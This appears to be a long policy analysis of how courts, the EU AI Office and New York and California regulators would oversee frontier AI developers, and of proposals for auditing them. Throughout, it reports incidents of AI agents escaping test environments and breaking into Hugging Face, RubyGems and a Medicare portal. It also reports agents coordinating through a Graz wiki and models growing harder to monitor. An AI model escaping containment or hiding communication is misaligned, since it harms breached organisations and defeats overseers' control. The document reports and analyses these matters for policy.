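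The public allegations that OpenAI broke SB 53 have come from outsiders. The Midas Project filed a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February and made a broader one in September, which Nolan and Forlini (2026) described in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In the framework it published in May, as SB 53 requires, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version, and later GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the models under a different internal framework, which did not cover loss of control. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

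The February dispute depended on an ambiguous sentence, but anyone can check whether a published document contains a risk tier. An outsider can't tell, though, whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately or never made the assessment. An examiner could find out in an afternoon by asking for the file. Months after the first complaint, Bonta had announced no penalty for either alleged breach. His office may be investigating, may have found OpenAI's explanation convincing, or may have decided to prioritize the hacking case because its staff was limited.

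The older laws carry small fines, so he may also have chosen them for the court order he could obtain. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. At that rate, 80 violations would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to rebuild the test environment would probably still cost OpenAI more.

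### How long cases take

| Case | Conduct or harm | Formal action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Facebook | Data collection from 2014 | Investigation, March 2018 | $5 billion settlement, July 2019 |
| *Garcia* | Death, February 2024 | Suit, October 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 |
| *Raine* | Death, April 2025 | Suit, August 2025 | Still in litigation, August 2026 |
| California and OpenAI | Hack, July 2026 | Suit, November 2026 | Pending |

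The fastest of these cases to be resolved took nearly two years from the harm to the settlement. Suits against social media companies over harm to children have taken longer. A federal court in California consolidated the suits in 2022, and the first trials did not begin until 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) noted that juries in New Mexico and California found companies liable in March 2026.

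The publisher Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence for copyright infringement in May 2020 for using its case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. A federal appeals court ruled on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). ROSS had shut down more than five years earlier, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, so winning the appeal would not have saved its business. The case took more than six years, and several generations of frontier AI models can be released and retired in that time.

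Authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 over pirated books did much better. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Copyright law sets a minimum payment for each work copied, so Anthropic could roughly estimate what losing would cost, and the figure was alarming. The settlement is 1,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Litigation can deter even very rich companies when the law sets large enough damages for each violation, but legislators have not done this for skipped safety tests.

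### What lawsuits do well

Lawsuits and investigations can force companies to produce documents they would rather keep private. When California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but it had told the state's investigators about more than 80, according to the complaint. The larger figure includes many events that did no damage and weren't successful attacks. A judge can penalise a company that refuses to answer, and Bonta may need that help, because he says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered.

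California has no standing examiner who might have obtained the larger figure earlier. The investigation started only because Hugging Face noticed an intruder. Compelled disclosure is therefore very useful for learning more about a known problem, but much less useful for finding one that nobody suspects.

Victims who sue can also win compensation, which inspectors rarely obtain for them. Bank examiners may prevent a bank failure, and a fine under SB 53 would punish a developer, but neither would cover a family's funeral costs or lost income after a parent's death. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually take such cases for a share of the winnings, so a family can sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars without paying hourly fees.

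Judges do not depend on the AI industry for information, budgets or future jobs in the way that specialist regulators may. Elected prosecutors are more exposed to pressure than judges are. The Los Angeles Times noted that budget projections credited AI investment with helping to turn California's large deficit into a surplus, and that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of that investment. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI despite its importance to the state's finances. The suit is some evidence that state officials will confront an important local employer, though one case can't prove that they are immune to economic pressure.

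Courts explain their decisions in public, and an appeal court's ruling binds the courts below it. The ROSS ruling now guides every federal trial judge in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, including in cases against companies that had no part in the dispute. Bank supervisors, by contrast, often settle the meaning of a rule in a confidential letter, which helps the bank that receives it but leaves its competitors unsure what the rule means.

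However, both cases in the table that have ended were settled, and settlements create no such rule. The judge's refusal to dismiss *Garcia* may persuade other judges, but it does not bind them, and the settlement ended any chance that an appeal court would rule on it. YouTube reached a confidential settlement in June 2026, a month before a trial in Los Angeles over harm to young users (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). Defendants have the most reason to settle when they expect to lose, so the cases most likely to produce a strict precedent are also likely to end before they do. Bereaved families who need the money can hardly be expected to refuse a settlement for the sake of later victims.

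### Harm that has not happened or cannot be traced

Private plaintiffs generally need an injury before they can sue for damages. If a developer skips its biological-weapons test and no one is harmed, no member of the public has a claim. An attorney general has more freedom, and in the OpenAI case Bonta is using public nuisance law to seek safeguards against future attacks. Hugging Face reported that the intruders reached only five customer datasets, so the state's argument depends much more on what the next escaped agent might do than on the damage this one did.

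If the judge agrees, courts will be able to do more to prevent AI accidents than economic models of liability assume, but they will still need an incident before they act. Bonta alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security and while his investigation was open, another agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before anyone intervened. An inspector could have discovered beforehand that the automatic shutdown did not work, but only if someone had thought to test it.

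Tracing a harm to its cause can be difficult even when a full record exists and the family knows which company to sue. Adam Raine's parents have seven months of his conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI argues that his own use of the product was to blame. In the Wan case, the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills patients who take their medicine. A jury will have to decide whether the chatbot's plan caused the death.

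When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it could not identify the model responsible, even though it had logs of about 17,600 actions and employed people who understand AI models as well as almost anyone. It found out because OpenAI came forward. A criminal who had used the same model to attack a hospital would have kept quiet, and the hospital might never have learned which developer's safeguards had failed.

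## The first public offices that supervise AI developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to demand information from AI developers and test their models, and the Commission can order changes and impose fines. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. By comparison, California has regulated the same companies under SB 53 since January 2026 without a dedicated inspectorate.

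All three regimes are too new for anyone to tell whether they make AI safer. But we can compare how they divide the work and ask what each office would have known about the incidents of 2026.

| | European Union | New York (from 2027) | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers file | Notices and safety reports on their most advanced models, reports of serious incidents | Incident reports and other required filings | Incident reports, summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
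| Who reads it | AI Office | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can demand more | AI Office | Attorney general, by investigating | Attorney general, by investigating |
| Who punishes | European Commission | Mainly the attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation |

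### What the AI Office can do

In Europe, developers had legal duties for a year before the Commission could penalise breaches. From August 2025, they had to notify the Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce its "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers such models can pose. Most of the relevant developers signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. Signatories promise to give the AI Office a safety report on each of these models by the time they release it.

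During that year the AI Office held private talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, with developers. The European Commission describes these talks as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. This is close to what Wills means by supervision. It also carries the risk the Federal Reserve took with Silicon Valley Bank, when its officials spent months on private requests while the problem got worse.

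Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the formal powers by article of the AI Act:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have someone else do so, and demand the access it needs.
- Article 93 lets it order a developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
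- Article 101 lets it impose fines, including for misleading answers and for refusing access to a model.

Before giving an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds another dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

These fines can be much larger than California's. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $300 million. In the worked example from economic theory, skipping a safeguard saved a developer $20 million a year. A $300 million fine would outweigh that saving even if the Commission caught only one breach in 14, whereas a $1 million fine would fall short even if California caught every breach. But the Commission has yet to fine anyone under these rules, and a first fine could be far below the maximum. Developers may worry more about the Commission's power to take a model off the European market, much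 as the threat of losing their electricity prompted the dirtiest factories in Gujarat to act.

The AI Office's access to developers' premises is less clear-cut. According to Mondaq, it can inspect premises and interview staff when it investigates certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model. For the models themselves, the Act lets the Office demand information and carry out evaluations.

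If a developer skips its biological-weapons test and leaves it out of its safety report, the AI Office should notice the gap. If the report falsely describes a test, the office can demand the logs or run the test itself. But a developer willing to invent a test might also invent the logs, and the office's own test would show only whether the model was dangerous, not whether the developer had tested it before release. American bank examiners had a similar problem in the 1860s, when they relied on statements written by bankers. The AI Office has a stronger threat than they did, because it could fine a developer 3 per cent of its revenue for a false answer.

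Employees may be the best check on such lies. They can report illegal conduct confidentially through a Commission tool, according to Fortune (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The EU therefore relies on people outside the regulator as well as its own monitoring, as Scotland did when it let guarantors attend the audits of judicial factors.

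### Enough people to check the answers

Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies as its enforcement powers took effect. Only about ten companies make the most advanced models, so this is a large staff for the workload compared with Britain's Public Guardianship Office, where each caseworker handled 164 cases. But a frontier model is much harder to check than a guardian's accounts. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

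Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that evaluating the models requires great expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission therefore sent developers guidance on how outside experts should carry out evaluations.

It is also trying to depend less on what developers tell it. Cornelißen reports that by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These evaluations could eventually serve the same purpose as the back-checks on pollution audits in Gujarat, where independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements.

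Critics think verification is still the weakest part of the system. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders to complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify details such as how much computing power a developer has used and what its evaluations found.

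### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend, which The Star quoted in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

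The AI Office sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. It asked how they kept their models secure, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. It sent questions about copyright and training data to about 20 other companies, many of which had not published the summary of their training data that the Act requires. The office did not need special access to make these requests, because anyone can see that a summary is missing. But an outsider could not have made the companies explain themselves.

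The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which understates their force. A developer that ignores a request about a model risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq. When the AI Office investigates certain finished products, however, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply.

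Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the companies had replied by 9 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The AI Office was still analysing the answers. Collecting thirty sets of replies is a quick way to learn what an industry does, and an inspectorate can do this without accusing anyone, which a prosecutor would find harder to justify. Whether the exercise improves safety depends on how the AI Office responds to poor answers.

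### From briefings to a possible investigation

The incidents of 2026 tested the AI Office before it had an established routine. According to The Financial Express, OpenAI had briefed the Commission on the Hugging Face intrusion by 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect. Anthropic had also briefed the Commission on tests in which its own models had hacked three organisations.

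Another case concerned a wiki in Graz, Austria, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. Cornelißen notes that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. Without the report's arrival date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported late or the Commission responded slowly.

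On 11 September Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Uuk writes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

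The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

California's attorney general moved faster without an inspectorate. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company admitted its part in the hack. If the Commission opens proceedings in December, it will have taken almost five months to reach an earlier stage of enforcement. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which was also questioning dozens of other companies and did not have its powers when the hack occurred. The Commission can fine a company without first winning a trial, so it may still finish sooner. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that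 by October the Commission was already facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement.

The AI Office also faces political pressure in the other direction. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects that the investigations could increase tension between the two governments. The office depends much less on OpenAI and Anthropic for jobs and tax revenue than California does, but the US government can retaliate against Europe over trade, which can give even an inspectorate that is independent of the firms it oversees a reason to hesitate.

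### Models that are still being tested

The Act may not cover the conduct the Commission most wants to investigate. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents occurred during tests, and legal experts questioned in October whether the Act covered them, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). MLex had reported in September that some lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether the EU should update the Act to cover models in testing.

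The case for the Commission rests on Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers from development as well as from use. On this reading, OpenAI would have broken the law by failing to foresee what its agents might do if they escaped from a test. The exemption should also matter less if a model was already on sale when the developer tested it. The Commission has declined to say which versions of the models were available in Europe.

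Developers can reply that the exemption would mean little if they could be fined whenever ordinary research went wrong. Both readings are reasonable, and Pistor and Xu expect gaps like this in any law. Their theory favours a regulator here, because the Commission can adopt an interpretation and act on it without waiting for an injured party to sue. A developer that disagrees can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

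If the developers win that argument, the AI Office will have the least authority when a model may be especially dangerous. At that stage, engineers sometimes turn down a model's safeguards to test what it can do, and nobody yet knows how well it will stay within its limits.

### New York's office

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

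The main addition to California's model is the office that will receive these reports. It will be part of the Department of Financial Services, whose staff already supervise banks and insurers and know how to question a company about its internal controls. The office will publish a yearly report. It will also be able to charge developers for its costs, and so will depend on them for income.

The office will have to rely mainly on the attorney general to punish violations it finds. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to file a required report or makes a false statement, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. An early version of the bill required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the amended Act does not.

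This separation between the examiner and the punisher resembles Scotland's, where the Accountant of Court reported misconduct to a judge. But the Accountant could also read the bank's ledgers and set the factor's pay, while the RAISE Act relies mostly on what developers file. Unless New York's office finds a way to check those filings, it may have trouble detecting false reports, even though it can quickly spot late ones. A $3 million penalty would also do little to deter the developer in the worked example.

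### California's emergency office

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report these incidents.

Every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This rule is useful because a dangerous model can work inside a company for months before customers see it. But the developer chooses what goes into a summary, and SB 53 gives the emergency office no right to demand the test records behind it. If an official there suspected that a summary left something out,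 the practical next step would be to tell the attorney general.

From 2027 the emergency office must also publish an anonymized yearly report on the incidents reported to it. These reports may help show a trend, but readers will not learn from them which company needs watching.

### Could Washington override the states?

Both state laws remain in place despite federal attempts to limit the states' role. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order could not repeal the states' statutes, which only Congress or a court can set aside.

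Since then, incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion have increased interest in federal oversight, and Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) noted reports in August that the White House was considering an independent regulator for AI models. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. This probably makes it harder to pass a law that cancels the states' rules without replacing them. Congress could still replace them with a federal inspectorate. That might be an improvement if the inspectorate could examine developers, but a loss if it could only collect documents and the states had to stop suing.

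### What each office would have known about Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into its systems, and OpenAI recognised its own agents from the announcement. If OpenAI recognised them that day, and if every regime had been in force and had counted the hack as a reportable incident, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
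|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 19 July |
| EU Code of Practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 21 July |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 31 July |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July. New York's office would have known two days earlier, the AI Office would have found out the same day, and California's emergency office might not have been told for another ten days. Two extra days could help officials warn other companies during an attack, but they would have made little difference here because the victim had already found the intruder.

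The emergency office was not entitled to a report, because California had said that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold. The amended RAISE Act borrows much of California's wording, so New York might have reached the same conclusion. The European rules fit the hack better, because the Code of Practice specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model.

None of these deadlines could have prevented the intrusion, because they begin only when a developer knows that something has gone wrong. Somebody would have had to examine the test environment beforehand. The AI Office came closest to having the power to ask about that environment, but the research exemption might have given OpenAI a reason to refuse, and in July the Commission could not yet fine OpenAI for refusing. The safety questions the Commission sent in August were also more about monitoring models after release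 than about containing them during tests.

### A Medicare portal and a missing record

The other incident is a harder test because the public did not hear about it for months. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The direct effects were minor, so the breach would almost certainly have fallen below California's threshold, and perhaps below the European one.

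A threshold based on damage makes sense for deciding which firms to punish, but it also filters out warnings. If an agent enters a government health portal and does no harm, the incident still shows that its developer cannot confine it to the systems it is meant to use. OpenAI had told California's investigators about roughly three times as many loss-of-control incidents as it had reported publicly. A supervisor who read a full list every month would have understood the trend much better than one who received a report only when somebody got hurt.

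A reporting deadline would have helped Australia only if OpenAI knew about the breach before September. If it knew in June, a five-day deadline would have produced a report more than two months before the government heard. But it is realistic that OpenAI did not find out until September. Virkkunen said in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

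In May, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. The attack became public in a similar way when outside researchers disclosed it on 11 September, four months later, according to Cornelißen. An inspectorate can punish a developer for hiding an incident like this, but it will not receive a report if the developer did not know it should write one. The inspectorate would have to ask beforehand whether the developer keeps records of everything its agents do and whether anyone looks at them.

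The three regimes require reports to their own officials, and Australia is outside all of them. Even if the AI Office had received a prompt report about the Medicare portal, the Australian government would have found out only if an official in Brussels had decided to pass the warning on.

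## Proposals for auditing AI developers and the first trials

The offices in Brussels, New York and California depend heavily on what developers choose to write down. Several proposals would give an examiner a more direct view of developers' work. They differ on whether the examiner should be a civil servant, a private auditor or an employee of a licensed private regulator, and on what should follow a bad finding. No government has tried any of them in full, but in 2026 some developers began voluntarily giving outsiders access, which gives some idea of what an auditor can learn and how it can use that knowledge.

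### Supervisors who can withhold permission

Wills proposes a law that would forbid developers to do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to government supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on what each developer was building, how it was protecting its models and how its tests had gone. They could ask for more information about anything that worried them and sit in on meetings. If a developer had skipped its biological-weapons test, for example, a supervisor at the release meeting could ask for the result. Supervisors' access would also cover models used only inside the company.

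At first, supervisors would mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. In the worked example from economic theory, skipping the safeguard was profitable unless a delay would cost the developer more than $19 million in lost sales. For a model expected to earn $10 million a day, a two-day delay would be enough.

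The examiners would be public servants, so no developer could choose or dismiss them. The government could pay them from taxes or, as New York intends to do, from fees charged to developers.

Wills expects developers to cooperate partly because those that are open with supervisors could earn lighter oversight. This would save staff time, but it also rewards firms for seeming open. Madoff's respected firm was able to mislead examiners by answering their questions with its own documents. Wills also sees supervision as a way to delay rigid rules while officials learn about the technology, but officials who are used to waiting may wait too long, as the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank.

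### Private auditors and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, proposes that private companies and non-profits audit AI developers. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four kinds of danger: deliberate misuse, models that behave in unintended ways, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would audit the whole company as well as its products, because a model can do damage before it is released.

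The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the company's own information, about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements, across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
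| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out any significant deception | Not yet feasible |

A level 1 auditor might well accept a developer's false statement that it had run a test. A level 2 auditor would be more likely to discover that the statement was false from governance records, staff interviews or data on the company's computer use. Only level 4 is meant to catch a developer that fakes all of this evidence, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

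Each audit would state the assumptions behind its conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse once those assumptions no longer held. For example, a developer that retrained its model in April could no longer cite its March approval. This would make it harder for developers to reassure customers with an old or shallow examination, as Madoff did.

The design is weakest on who pays the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but would let auditing start before one is found. In the meantime, auditors would disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. These rules are useful, but similar ones did not stop auditors in Gujarat from inventing readings when the factories they audited chose and paid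 them.

To check the auditors, the proposal recommends a non-profit body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could take away an auditor's accreditation.

An audit could not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. After a bad finding, the developer's board and executives would receive the full report, the public would get a summary or a redacted version, and a regulator might in some cases see everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that customers and insurers could put pressure on the developer, and that governments could make audits a condition of buying AI for sensitive uses. A developer that sold mainly to consumers could more easily ignore such an audit than one that badly wanted a defence contract.

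The contributors include employees of METR and Apollo Research, which already examine developers' models. They know the practical difficulties better than most, but their employers would gain influence if governments adopted the idea.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies more power. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they propose that the government decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a regulator and follow its rules, but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the government's targets. Officials would supervise the regulators and revoke the licence of any that failed.

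This works best where accidents are common enough to count. If one regulator's clients have twice as many injuries as another's, officials will notice. But officials can't count the AI catastrophes each regulator has prevented, so for the worst risks they would have to judge the regulators' methods. That takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to save the government from hiring.

Developers would also be tempted to choose a lenient regulator. The threat of losing their licences is meant to keep regulators strict, but that threat is hard to carry out when there are few regulators. If three regulators served five developers, revoking one regulator's licence might leave two developers with nobody to examine them until another regulator had learned their systems.

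American states have taken up a milder version, the independent verification organisation. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which sets requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence. The law takes effect on 1 January and the framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. CIO Dive reported that the governor also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

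The bill gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to take the required steps for selecting and regulating verification organisations, according to CalMatters. Virginia's HB 797, which became law in April 2026, only requires a legislative commission to study whether such a framework would work, according to PolicyRisk. MLex (2026) still expects California's laws to be a first step towards compulsory audits, because a state needs qualified auditors before it can order companies to hire them.

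How well an audit scheme protects the public depends heavily on what a developer gets for passing. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries. McNerney's office lists no such defence among the features of the signed law, but the idea could easily return as a way to attract developers to a voluntary scheme. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a family suing over a chatbot would be worse off if the company could defend itself with a certificate from an assessor it had chosen.

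### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

The chief executive of Anthropic has proposed a mixture of these designs. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law on 30 November:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
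3. Independent evaluators would work inside each developer with access like an employee's.
4. A developer would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build the next one.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Under a proposal described in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could use a defined administrative process to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators would work more like inspectors. In a September essay, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was following its stated practices. They would also report incidents and look at how a company trained its models.

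Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules, which is Shavell's position too. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones.

Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily, but less than Amodei thinks the law should require. It plans to try a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period in the plan, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Competition probably explains the difference, because a company that waited 90 days on its own would fall behind its rivals, while a law would make them all wait.

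David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). He meant that established companies were asking for rules that would burden their competitors. He argued that large laboratories can spread the fixed cost of assessments over huge sales of a few models, but that the approach would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building.

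The arithmetic supports part of this argument. If compliance cost $3 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.03 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $5 million would spend 60 per cent. But Anthropic's earlier framework for federal rules would exempt that start-up. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers only developers that train models above a very high computing-power threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

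Exemptions for small firms may not last. Anthropic itself suggests reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do, since dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. The rules could then cover some small firms. Permanent exemptions would also have a drawback, because safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

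The better evidence for suspicion is an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Amodei answered Calvin at length and now opposes broad limits on state laws. Legislators can accept Amodei's principles without letting any developer write the test for when officials may overrule it.

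Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded by calling again for a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has come closest to testing these ideas. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, might sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR published reviews of both a February version and a revised March version. In May, METR (2026) similarly reviewed a report on AI that automates AI research, and promised a further review if Anthropic's final public version contained changes that affected METR's opinion.

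Secrecy was not much of a problem at that stage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had not withheld from the public any information important to its conclusions, except where noted.

METR was more critical in the autumn. In August, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report on three dangers: models that act against their makers' intentions, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the first in detail.) On 20 October, METR published its review of the section on the first danger. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards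 and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the published evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider could not have learned this from the public report, which is a good reason to give auditors inside access.

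In its second, deeper investigation, METR used Anthropic's internal data. It estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup. METR's staff had not expected to find so much acceleration. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

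Anthropic redacted some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions about risk and the analysis of what might slow progress. The company said that publishing the material could help other developers speed up. This concern is reasonable, and a public inspectorate would face it too. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR about the acceleration, as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

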